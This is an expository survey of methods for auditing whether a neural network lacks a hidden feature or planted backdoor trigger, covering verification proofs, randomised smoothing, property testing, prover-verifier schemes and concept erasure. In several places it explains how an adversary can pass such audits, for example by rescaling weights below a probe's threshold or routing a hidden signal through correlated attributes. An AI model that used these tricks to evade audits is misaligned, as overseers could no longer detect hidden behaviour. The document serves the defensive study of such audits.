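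These outputs can be combined into rules such as "if the sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". An input breaks this rule if the probes for red and octagonal are both above their thresholds but the stop sign score is below its threshold. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose using gradients to search for such inputs, but they present the idea as work in progress and report no experiments. Because each condition is a linear inequality on an output, a verifier could in principle also prove that no input satisfies all three conditions.

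The simplest rule for an absence audit is that the output of the concept's probe never exceeds its threshold. A weaker rule allows the network to detect a secret sticker, as long as detecting it doesn't change the network's answer to "speed limit". Any network in which the sticker probe never fires satisfies the weaker rule, even if the probe never fires because it is bad at recognising stickers. Dankworth and Schwalbe note that simple visual concepts may appear mainly in early layers and fade in later ones, so the auditor has to choose the layer carefully.

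### Proofs shortened by understanding the mechanism

Insight into the 30 cancelling pairs reduced the number of cases from 268 million to 60. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tests whether understanding a trained network can shorten proofs in the same way. It uses one-layer transformers that read K numbers and return the largest. These transformers have attention but no other nonlinear layers. The goal is to prove a lower bound on how often the network is right.

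If the input is a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, an auditor could build a proof by trying all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible lists. Suppose the auditor works out that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. The auditor can then compare the attention given to each pair of numbers, which takes 64², or 4,096, comparisons, and calculate a worst-case bound on everything this explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that their proofs took less computation when they used more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

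*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the verifier as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. If the program is sound, the bound holds even if the explanation is false, though it may be looser. An auditor could therefore use a developer's explanation without trusting the developer.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never covers a trained network completely, so the proof has to allow for the errors from all the unexplained parts adding up in the worst direction. If 100 unexplained terms each have a size of 0.1, their worst-case sum is 10, while with random signs they would typically add up to about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case, but that would remove the protection against an adversary who chose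 the weights.

An accuracy bound below 100% is also too weak to show that the feature is absent, because even the firing unit is inactive on all strings but one. The explanation therefore has to account for every exception.

### From a direction to a concept

A correct proof covers only the direction and the threshold that the auditor chose, so an adversary can make the proof succeed without removing the feature. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). The adversary can therefore multiply the firing unit's weights and its constant b by 0.01, and multiply the weights that carry its output to the next layer by 100. The network still computes the same function, but the unit's activation never exceeds 0.01. An auditor who had set the threshold at 0.5 would correctly prove that no input reaches it, even though the network still recognises s. The adversary could also move the computation to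 a unit that the direction w does not cover.

The same gap can appear without an adversary. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give the example of a request about growing a pathogen culture, whose most active sparse-autoencoder features describe pathogens. After a small paraphrase, the most active features describe workplace culture. To measure how common this is, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording, dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. For GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym gave an average overlap of at most 0.37, and rephrasing the whole sentence gave at most 0.13. For the larger Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.78 and 0.54. Part of the change may come from the models themselves, since GPT-2 also changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the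 single-word replacements. Even so, an auditor who proved that a "pathogen" feature stays inactive on a set of paraphrases might be certifying a model that handles the same request with other features.

Ladner and Althoff also tried to prove which features stay active. After they retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to make it easier to verify, they could prove this for only two or three of the top 20 features. They verified each layer separately because the tools do not scale to the whole model. They built each layer's set of possible activations from the paraphrases they had tried, so the proof does not rule out an allowed sentence whose activations fall outside that set.

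Probes can test how well a direction captures a concept, but the auditor can cover part of the gap by also proving a claim about the network's behaviour. For example, the auditor might prove that the network never answers "speed limit" for any allowed image of a stop sign with a sticker. This proof holds however the network represents stickers, because rescaling a unit or moving its computation elsewhere leaves the output unchanged.

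Proving that no input produces the forbidden behaviour takes more compute than proving that none activates the feature, because the bounds have to pass through every remaining layer, which loosens them and adds more ReLUs to split. It also requires a formula for the behaviour. Such a formula is easy to write for a classifier with a fixed list of answers, but nobody has one for "helps to plan a cyberattack". The auditor could score the answers with a second network and prove that the score stays low, but this leaves the problem of specifying the behaviour unsolved, because the proof depends on how well the score captures it.

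A proof about language may have to leave out a lot, as one of the competition's benchmarks shows. Its designers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the numbers for that sentence and its paraphrases. The task was to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly, or to find a counterexample. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 tasks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof does not cover a new paraphrase that lands outside the box, and it takes no account of the language model that produced the numbers.

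Proving that a network never produces a behaviour doesn't make the internal proof redundant. The behavioural claim holds if the unit fires but is disconnected from the output, yet anyone who can restore the missing weight can bring the behaviour back. Only a bound on the unit itself would show that it can still fire.

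## Randomised verification

For large networks, current tools can prove that a feature is absent only in small neighbourhoods of known inputs. Randomised audits need less computation and can still give a stated guarantee, but for a weaker claim. The guarantee may apply only to an averaged version of the feature, exclude features that depend on few weights, or hold only if the auditor's search is as capable as the developer's.

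### Averaging a feature over noise

Randomised smoothing replaces a feature with its average over random noise. Let h(x) be a feature scaled so that its value always lies between 0 and 1. The smoothed feature is

ĥ(x) = average of h(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I),

which means that every coordinate of the input receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This average changes slowly even where h jumps, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs cover almost the same region.

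Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how slowly for classifiers, and *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) extends the theorem to any function with values between 0 and 1. If ĥ(x) = q, then at every input within distance r of x the smoothed feature is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ).

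Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose the smoothed feature is 0.01 at x. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, moving σ away from x can raise it to at most Φ(−1.33), or about 0.09, and moving 2σ can raise it to at most 0.37. The worst case is a feature that is 1 beyond a flat boundary 2.33σ from x and 0 on the near side. At x, 1% of the noisy copies cross that boundary. Moving σ straight towards the boundary leaves it 1.33σ away, and 9% cross. No other feature with the same average at x can rise faster, so the limit cannot be improved without knowing more about the network.

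The auditor has to estimate q by running the network on noisy copies of x. If a feature that is always 0 or 1 stays at 0 in n copies, the reasoning behind the 3/n bound limits q to about ln(1/α)/n. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, q is at most 0.00007, and the smoothed feature is at most 0.0025 at a distance of σ. The number of copies needed rises quickly with distance. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, showing that the smoothed feature stays below one half out to 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, all with the feature at 0, and 5σ takes 24 million.

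The method's main advantage is that it assumes nothing about the network, so it works on networks too large for bound propagation. Cohen and colleagues applied it to a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, when no other certified method had been shown to work at that scale. They certified the correct answer for 49% of test images against any change of length 0.5, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and for 12% at length 3. A sticker that changes 36 colour values from 0 to 1 is a change of length 6.

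Noise also makes the classifier less accurate. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several negative results that suggest smoothed models cannot avoid this trade-off.

For an absence audit, the more serious problem is that the limit applies to the smoothed feature and leaves the original one unbounded. Consider

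h(x) = ReLU(1 − 1000 · (|x₁ − s₁| + … + |x₃₀ − s₃₀|)).

A ReLU network can compute this function, which behaves exactly like the firing unit on binary strings. On inputs with fractional values, it is above 0 only if the total difference from s is below 0.001. With σ = 0.5, adding noise to s produces an input in that region with probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The smoothed feature is therefore practically 0 everywhere, including at s, where the original feature is 1.

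Smoothing can also raise the value of an absent feature. Noise turns the digits of s into fractions and pushes the silent unit's pre-activation above 0 about half the time. With σ = 0.5 and activations capped at 1, smoothing changes the silent unit's value at s from 0 to 0.43 and the firing unit's from 1 to 0.57.

The guarantee becomes useful if the deployed system runs on the smoothed feature, with fresh noise at every use. An adversary who submits the exact string s would then gain nothing from the narrow spike described above. Cohen and colleagues run their classifier this way, taking a vote over noisy copies of the image for each prediction. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier returned no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. The developer has to accept slower predictions and some missing answers permanently, and the auditor has to check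 that nobody switches the noise off.

### Reading a random part of the weights

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies algorithms that inspect a small random part of an object to decide whether the object has a property or is far from having it. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) applies this to neural networks by sampling weights instead of inputs.

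The basic network has n binary inputs, m hidden ReLU units and one output. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and there are no biases. The network outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its hidden activations is positive, and 0 otherwise. The absence claim is that the network outputs 0 on every input. Deciding exactly whether this claim holds is NP-hard, so the tester only has to distinguish networks that satisfy it from networks that are far from satisfying it.

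A network is (ε, δ)-close to always outputting 0 if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer could produce a network that outputs 1 on at most a fraction δ of all input strings. If no such change exists, the network is (ε, δ)-far. The tester works as follows:

1. Choose s inputs and t hidden units at random. Read the weights between them and the weights from those hidden units to the output.
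2. Multiply the weighted sum of this small network by nm/(st), which makes it an estimate of the full network's sum.
3. Subtract a safety margin of εnm/16.
4. Try all 2ˢ settings of the chosen inputs, with every other input at 0. Reject the network if any setting gives a positive result, and accept it otherwise.

The sample sizes are s = 2²⁰ ln(1/(ελ))/ε² and t = 2³⁰ ln(1/(ελ))/ε⁴, rounded up, where λ is the permitted probability of error. The tester reads (s + 1)t weights, which is O(ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶), regardless of the network's size. If the network always outputs 0, the tester accepts it with probability at least 1 − λ. If the network is far from always outputting 0, the tester rejects it with probability at least 1 − λ, provided that δ is at least e^(−n/16). The tester may accept or reject a network that sometimes outputs 1 but is not far from always outputting 0.

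The proof first shows that a far network must have some input on which the weighted sum exceeds εnm/8. Suppose it had none. If fewer than εm hidden units have positive output weights, setting those weights to 0 would make the network always output 0. Otherwise, one could take εm of these units, change their output weights to −1 and change all their incoming weights to 1. Each would then subtract the number of ones in the input, which is more than n/4 for all but a fraction e^(−n/16) of strings. Together they would lower the sum by at least εnm/8, enough to make the output 0 on nearly every string. In both cases the network would be close, which contradicts the assumption that it is far.

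On the input where the sum is large, the sampled network's estimate is very likely to be within εnm/16 of the true sum, so it stays above the safety margin and the tester rejects. If the network always outputs 0, the tester can wrongly reject it when sampling error makes one of the 2ˢ settings look positive. Each setting is a valid input to the full network, whose sum is never positive, so this mistake requires an error as large as the safety margin. Choosing t much larger than s makes it unlikely that any of the 2ˢ settings has such an error.

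Nobody could run this tester as stated. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, it would sample 556 million inputs and 57 trillion hidden units, read about 3 × 10²² weights and try 2^(556 million) settings. Czumaj and Sohler did not try to optimise the constants, and they present the work as a study of how a network's local structure relates to what it computes. They also extend the tester to ℓ hidden layers, but the number of queries grows as ε^(−8ℓ), apart from a logarithmic factor. With three layers and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁴ queries before any constants.

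### When sampling weights beats sampling inputs

Some networks almost never output 1 on random inputs, even though the weights responsible make up a noticeable share of the network. Czumaj and Sohler construct such a network with one group of inputs that raises the weighted sum and a second group, twice as large, that lowers it. Each 1 in the second group lowers the sum by twice as much as each 1 in the first group raises it, so the output is 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many 1s as the second.

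With n = 30,000 and ε = 1/90,000, the groups have 1,000 and 2,000 inputs. A random string has about 500 ones in the first group and 1,000 in the second, and the probability that the output is 1 is at most e^(−125), or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. An auditor who samples random inputs will almost certainly never see an output of 1. For a fixed ε, the number of random inputs needed to see one grows exponentially with n, while the number of weights the tester reads stays the same.

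This saving depends on letting the tester sometimes reject a network that always outputs 0. A tester that never makes this mistake has to read on the order of m weights, where m is the number of hidden units. After it has read m/4 weights, whatever it has seen, the unread weights could still make the network always output 0, so it cannot safely reject. Czumaj and Sohler give a tester that never makes this mistake and reads O(m ln(m/λ)/ε²) weights. It rejects only after finding a witness, an input on which the full network outputs 1. It can still certify a network that has the feature, which is the more dangerous mistake for an auditor.

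The definition of "far" also assumes that all input strings are equally likely. Czumaj and Sohler consider a tester that must work for an unknown distribution, from which it can draw strings and read them digit by digit. They prove that such a tester needs at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries for every constant k above 1. As k grows, the exponent approaches 1, so the number of queries needed is almost proportional to the number of inputs.

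The argument for k = 2 uses two kinds of network that the tester cannot tell apart until it finds a hidden pairing of the inputs. The pairing is random, and the unknown distribution produces only strings in which both inputs in one pair are 1 and all other inputs are 0. Half the hidden units have an output weight of 1 and half have −1. All weights from the inputs to the hidden units are 1 or −1.

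In the first kind of network, each incoming weight of a positive unit is 1 with probability 1/2, and each incoming weight of a negative unit is 1 with probability 2/3. A hidden unit has activation 2 if both weights from the active pair are 1, and 0 otherwise. The average activation is therefore 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 for positive units and 2 × 4/9 = 8/9 for negative ones. Because the negative units have the higher average, the network outputs 0.

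The second kind differs only in that both inputs of a pair have the same weight to any given positive unit. Half the time, both weights are therefore 1, which raises the average activation of the positive units to 1 and makes the network output 1 on every string the distribution produces. Each weight on its own has the same probabilities as before, so the tester cannot distinguish the two kinds until it checks both members of some pair. Finding a pair by chance takes about √n attempts, as in the birthday problem.

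An absence audit is closer to this harder problem than to the uniform one, because an adversary can choose which inputs the network receives.

### Why one rare trigger counts as close

Suppose the firing unit is one of 1,000 hidden units, and the only one with a positive output weight. Setting that weight to 0 produces a network that always outputs 0. This changes only one output weight in 1,000, so the original network counts as close for any ε of at least 0.001, even with δ = 0. The tester may therefore accept the network without violating its guarantee. The twins need a bias, which Czumaj and Sohler's networks lack, but the same argument applies to any single hidden unit.

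The second parameter, δ, would also be too loose to rule out the firing unit. For n = 30, δ must be at least e^(−30/16), or about 0.15, so a network that outputs 1 on up to 15% of strings counts as close without any changes. The firing unit's rate is far below 15%.

Even a tester that read every weight would accept the network, because the safety margin it subtracts is larger than the firing unit's contribution to the output. With ε = 0.01, 30 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the margin is 0.01 × 30 × 1,000/16, or about 19, while the unit contributes at most 1.

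Another theorem in the paper shows how loose the definition is. Every network of this type is close either to always outputting 0 or to outputting 1 on every string that contains a one, provided that ε is at least 1/m and at least 2√(ln(2/δ)/n). For n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, an ε of 0.005 is enough if the network has at least 200 hidden units. A network can therefore output 1 on nearly half of all strings and still count as close to always outputting 0.

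In property testing, the distance measures how many weights someone would have to change to remove a behaviour. An adversary who knows a trigger can exploit the behaviour without changing any weights, so an easily removed behaviour can be just as dangerous as one spread throughout the network. Property testing could help an auditor rule out behaviour that involves a large share of the weights, but a backdoor is likely to involve far fewer.

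### Checking an untrusted prover

A developer usually has more data and computing power than an auditor. Interactive proofs let a weak party, the verifier, use the work of a powerful party, the prover, without trusting it. The verifier asks questions that depend on its own random choices, and the protocol makes a dishonest prover unlikely to answer all of them convincingly.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) recounts that Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff applied this idea to machine learning in 2021 as PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. The prover claims to have found a rule that predicts labels almost as well as the best rule in a stated family. With high probability, the verifier should accept if the prover is honest, and should either reject or still end up with a rule close to the best if the prover cheats.

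An auditor could test whether a feature is absent by checking the claim that no probe in a stated class predicts it better than a constant guess. The developer, acting as the prover, could do the computationally demanding search for a better probe, and the auditor could check the result using labelled activations from a source that the developer cannot influence. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* constructs protocols for certain classes of Boolean functions, some of which need fewer resources than learning without a prover. Probes on the activations of a large network would need their own protocols.

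A protocol's guarantees can also depend on the distribution of inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) uses a definition with two sets of distributions. An honest prover must succeed on the first set, and a dishonest prover must fail on the second. If the second set contains every distribution, a wrong assumption about the inputs may lead the auditor to refuse a deserved certificate, but it does not weaken the protection against a dishonest prover. The paper also relates PAC verification to identity testing, which uses a limited family of tests to check whether an unknown distribution matches a known one. It counts only the verifier's samples and ignores the resources the prover needs, which could be large for a real network.

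### A helpful and a hostile prover

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, use provers to check which parts of an input a classifier relies on. The classifier, Arthur, sees only a fragment of each input, such as a few pixels of an image, and answers with one of two classes or "Don't know". Merlin chooses fragments that help Arthur to find the correct class. Morgana chooses fragments that lead him to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who sent a fragment. (Wäldchen and colleagues call the fragments features, but they are parts of the input and not properties computed inside the network.)

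Morgana is necessary because Merlin and Arthur could otherwise develop a secret code. Suppose every photograph of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show sea for boats and sky for islands. Arthur would always be right, although neither fragment is evidence of the class. Morgana can break the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to stop accepting such fragments, and Merlin has to send ones that distinguish the classes.

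The guarantee uses two error rates, which anyone can measure on test data:

- Completeness: in each class, Arthur gives the correct answer to Merlin's fragment with a probability of at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: in each class, Morgana's fragment leads Arthur to the wrong class with a probability of at most ε_s. "Don't know" does not count as wrong.

The quantity of interest is the precision of Merlin's fragments. Take the fragment that Merlin chooses for a random input, and then draw another input that contains the same fragment. Precision is the probability that both inputs belong to the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

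precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B),

where B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. With equal classes, ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.01 and κ/α = 1, precision is at least 94%. If κ/α is 10, the bound falls to 85%. If it is 100, the bound is 44%, which is less than a random guess would achieve.

The parameter α is Morgana's success rate at fooling Arthur divided by Merlin's success rate at convincing him. Both rates are measured on inputs that contain a fragment Merlin uses successfully, and α takes the value for the less favourable class. The auditor can supply Morgana, but her search must be about as powerful as that of the developer's Merlin. For a table with 14 columns and fragments of seven columns, she can try all 3,432 combinations. Images require a heuristic search, and a weak one would make Arthur look sounder than he is.

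The other parameter, κ, measures a peculiarity of the data. In one example, the first class has six images with a different fruit in each, plus one image with six fish. The second class has six images with a different one of those fish in each, plus one image with all six fruits. Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. Every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so the precision is only 50%. But Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two images with six objects, which make up one in seven images in each class. Here κ is 6, and the formula gives a lower bound of 36% on the precision.

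Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. κ is at most the largest number of possible fragments in any one input, but that number is extremely large if a fragment can be any set of pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would find it computationally hard to exploit a large κ even if one exists. In their tests on images of handwritten digits, the bound calculated with a modest κ/α never exceeded the measured precision, though it became much looser for small fragments.

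They also tested whether a developer could hide the basis of a decision. Using census data, they trained a hiring classifier to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one of 12 attributes and received a penalty for showing sex. Without a soundness requirement, he learned to show education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could discriminate without seeing sex. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex. A larger penalty made him hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45% and the discrimination stopped.

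The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. With these attributes included, Merlin could signal sex through them and keep soundness high, since they carry that information. An auditor who never sees sex in the fragments therefore cannot conclude that the decision is independent of it.

This method would miss a planted trigger for a different reason. Morgana can only choose fragments of the inputs she receives, so if no test image contains the secret sticker, she can never show it to Arthur. Both measured error rates then stay the same whether or not he responds to it.

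## Showing that no probe can read the feature

An auditor with white-box access can also try to show guardedness, which means that no probe in a stated class predicts the concept from a layer's activations better than a constant guess. For linear probes, a simple and exact condition determines when all of them fail. Ruling out every possible probe requires the activations and the concept to be statistically independent, which no finite amount of data can confirm in general.

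### Training a probe

To build a probe, the auditor collects inputs labelled for the concept, runs the network on them and records the activations at one layer. Training adjusts the probe's weights so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible on part of this data. The auditor then scores the probe on the rest and compares that score with the score of a constant guess, which ignores the activations.

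A probe that beats the constant guess shows that the activations carry information about the concept. If a probe fails to beat it, the activations may carry no such information, but the class of probes could also be too simple, the data unsuitable, or the training stopped at poor weights.

For example, a probe on the firing unit learns nothing from a million random strings because they almost never include s. An auditor who doesn't know s cannot add it to the data.

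A probe's accuracy depends on training effort, even if the probe class and the data stay the same. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, with dialect as a proxy for race. They trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict race from the network's representation, and at the same time trained the network to make the probe fail. The probe ended at 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They then froze the network and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, so the class contained weights that predicted race better than chance, but training the first probe had not found them.

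A probe trained afterwards predicted race with 59.7% accuracy on tweets that the network had not seen while learning to hide race. Probes for three other combinations of task and attribute reached accuracies between 57.3% and 63.1%. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced the leakage, but none removed it completely.

### Information that a class of probes can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much a class of probes V can learn about a concept Y from activations X. Each probe assigns a probability to every label, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average penalty that any probe in the class achieves, and H_V(Y) the lowest that a constant guess achieves. The usable information, in bits, is

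I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The layer guards the concept against V if this is zero, or below a stated tolerance.

If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information of X and Y, which is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, that is, when the activations have the same distribution whatever the value of the concept. Independence also makes the usable information zero for every smaller class, so it rules out all probes.

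The gap between what a limited class of functions can extract and what any function could extract can be very large. Someone with unlimited computing power can recover the plaintext of an encrypted message, but an ordinary language-processing program can predict almost nothing from it. As Xu and colleagues point out, decrypting the message increases the usable information without adding any mutual information. A network's later layers can likewise make information in earlier activations easier to use, so the same kind of probe can fail at one layer and succeed at the next.

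Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, but the guarantee can be weak. Suppose that every log-probability lies between −B and B. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from n examples differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random labels. Take 100,000 examples, δ = 0.025 and probes that never give a label less than a 1% chance, so that B is 6.6. The second term alone is then 0.11 bits. A probe that is right 70% of the time about a balanced yes-or-no concept extracts about 0.12 bits, so an estimate of zero barely rules it out. The actual error may be much smaller, but the guarantee gets weaker as the class gets richer, because R grows.

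### When every linear probe fails

The earlier example used two independent activations, a and b, and the concept "exactly one of them is 1". If each activation is +1 or −1 with equal probability instead of 1 or 0, the concept depends only on the product ab, which is −1 when the concept holds and +1 otherwise.

The average of a times the product ab is the average of a²b, which is the average of b, or 0. So a doesn't covary with the product, and by symmetry neither does b, which means a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess. A linear probe that is also given the term ab can read the concept perfectly. The mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no concept, while the information usable by linear probes is 0. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this possibility for highly nonlinear encodings in general.

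The same calculation works for any layer. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that these three statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss.
- The mean activations are the same for every value of the concept.
- Every activation has zero covariance with the concept.

A layer linearly guards a concept if its mean activation is the same for every value of the concept. No linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction, provided the loss is convex. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss on the examples with one value of the concept is at least the loss of its average prediction on them. For a linear probe, that average prediction is its prediction at the mean activation. If the means are all equal, this prediction is the same for every value of the concept, so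 making it every time does at least as well as using the probe. Conversely, if the means differ, tilting a constant probe slightly along the difference lowers its cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers.

The usual losses for training probes are convex, but accuracy is not a convex loss. The rule "answer +1 if a + b > 1, and −1 otherwise" is right at three of the four points, even though the layer linearly guards the product. An auditor who wants to rule out every linear rule that does better than chance therefore needs a stronger condition than zero covariance.

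### Removing the covariance

If the covariance isn't zero, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes it with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

For an activation vector x, this works as follows:

1. Subtract μ, the mean activation vector.
2. Multiply by W, the whitening matrix, which rescales and mixes the activations so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
3. Apply P, which keeps only the directions that covary with the concept. A yes-or-no concept has at most one.
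4. Multiply by W⁺ to undo the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from x.

Suppose the concept y and an unrelated quantity u are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the layer's activations are (y + u, u). Only the first activation covaries with y. Setting it to zero would guard y but also delete a copy of u. LEACE instead uses the correlation between the activations to separate y from u, and returns (u, u). Its mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the first activation to zero. Belrose and colleagues prove that no affine transformation (a linear one plus a constant) removes the covariance with a smaller mean squared change.

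After LEACE was applied to the language model BERT's representations of short biographies, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

When the concept is the product of a and b, its covariance with the activations is zero, so P is zero and LEACE returns every activation unchanged (r(x) = x). A probe with a product term can still read the concept perfectly, even though the layer passes the exact test for linear guardedness.

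### Leaks through a classifier's answer

If the network applies a classifier to the guarded layer, the classifier's predictions can reveal the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies log-linear classifiers, which turn linear scores into probabilities and predict the most likely class.

They prove that if the classifier has only two classes, its answers reveal no more about a yes-or-no concept than the guarded layer does. The proof assumes probes that report only two confidence levels, one on each side of a straight boundary. The result can fail if the layer is guarded only against ordinary log-linear probes. Such probes learn nothing about the product from the layer with a and b, but a classifier that answers "yes" when a + b > 1 does so only at (1, 1), so a "yes" reveals that the product is +1. The theorem doesn't cover this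 layer because a probe with two confidence levels can already learn something about the product by using the rule that is right at three of the four points.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version based on accuracy. Suppose both values of the concept are equally common and no linear classifier's accuracy exceeds that of a constant guess by more than ε. Then the output frequencies of a two-class linear classifier differ between the two groups by at most 4ε, summed over both outputs. For a and b, ε is 0.25, so the bound is 1. The "yes" rule reaches this bound because it outputs "yes" for half the inputs whose product is +1 and for none of the others.

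With four classes, the leak can be complete. A classifier that chooses the largest of the four scores a + b, −a + b, −a − b and a − b reveals the signs of a and b, and so their product, even though each score is linear and has zero covariance with the product. Ravfogel and colleagues edited BERT representations to hide gender from log-linear probes, then trained classifiers to leak it through their answers. Four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked much less. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so linear guardedness at its last layer doesn't guarantee that its choice of words is independent of the concept.

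### Erasing a concept from every probe

Making the activations independent of the concept would defeat all probes, but it limits how much other information the activations can keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that the erased activations can retain at most H(X|A) bits about the original activations X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept A is known. The pair (a, b) contains 2 bits, and the limit is 1 bit when the concept is their product. Deleting b and keeping a reaches this limit, because a alone is independent of the product.

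The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible activation vectors and that no vector occurs with two different values of the concept. The paper justifies the first assumption using the example of word embeddings, since a language has finitely many words. This assumption fits a fixed dictionary better than a language model's activations, which depend on all the preceding text. An adversary could write a text whose activation vector is not on the auditor's list.

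Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, work with continuous activations. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection after which the groups with different concept values have the same distribution. It measures the difference between two groups by

average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 × average k between the groups,

where k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/(2σ²)) is the similarity of two activation vectors. With unlimited data, this is zero only if the distributions are identical. It therefore detects the product of a and b, which covariance misses. For σ = 1 the difference is 0.75, and projecting onto a alone reduces it to 0.

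For σ = 10, however, the difference is only 0.0004 before any erasure, and sampling noise could easily hide it. Saillenfest and Lemberger set σ to the average distance between the activation vectors. They run LEACE first, because approximately matching the distributions may leave a difference in means that a linear probe can read. They report state-of-the-art erasure on many benchmarks, including word embeddings, biographies and tweets. Projecting onto fewer dimensions can remove more of the concept, but it also loses more of the other information.

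Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that such nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees, so it is uncertain whether the concept is gone or just harder to recover. They train an encoder to produce the erased representation and a decoder to reconstruct the original activations from that representation and the concept's true value. The training penalises reconstruction errors and dependence between the representation and the concept. For a and b, whose product is the concept, the encoder could keep a, and the decoder could recover b by multiplying a by that product.

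Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the representation is independent of the concept, then no probe can read the concept and no other deterministic representation independent of the concept retains more information. The theorem assumes that the activations come from the concept and a second factor independent of it, and its entropy argument covers discrete variables. Its main limitation for an absence audit is that it assumes the representation is independent of the concept. The new result is about how much other information the representation retains. They say that training on finite data may not achieve perfect reconstruction or independence, and they check the outcome with nonlinear probes and dependence tests.

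### Side information and new data

Someone who already knows a related fact may be able to read a concept that a probe cannot read from the activations alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a tube.

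The researchers applied LEACE to an X-ray model's representations. They measured leakage as the probability that a randomly chosen image with a tube scores higher than a randomly chosen image without one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Check after LEACE | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Diagnosis alone, without the representation | 0.886 |
| Best probe of the representation, new images | 0.804 |
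| Best probe given the diagnosis too, comparing images with the same diagnosis | 0.771 |

LEACE guarantees the 0.500 by construction. The representation still contains information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, because the probe scores 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help. The overall score of 0.804 doesn't show this, because the diagnosis alone predicts tubes better than that.

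He and colleagues prove that linear erasers cannot avoid part of this leakage. If the task and the concept are associated, an eraser that hides the concept from linear probes both across all examples and within each task label must also remove the linear signal for the task. For example, X-rays with tubes would normally have a higher average score for a collapsed lung. To make the averages equal, the eraser has to shift images with tubes relative to images without them, or separate the diagnoses differently in the two groups. A probe can detect either change among patients with the same diagnosis. An eraser fitted within each diagnosis avoids this conflict, but the best probe still scored 0.767 against it in the experiment.

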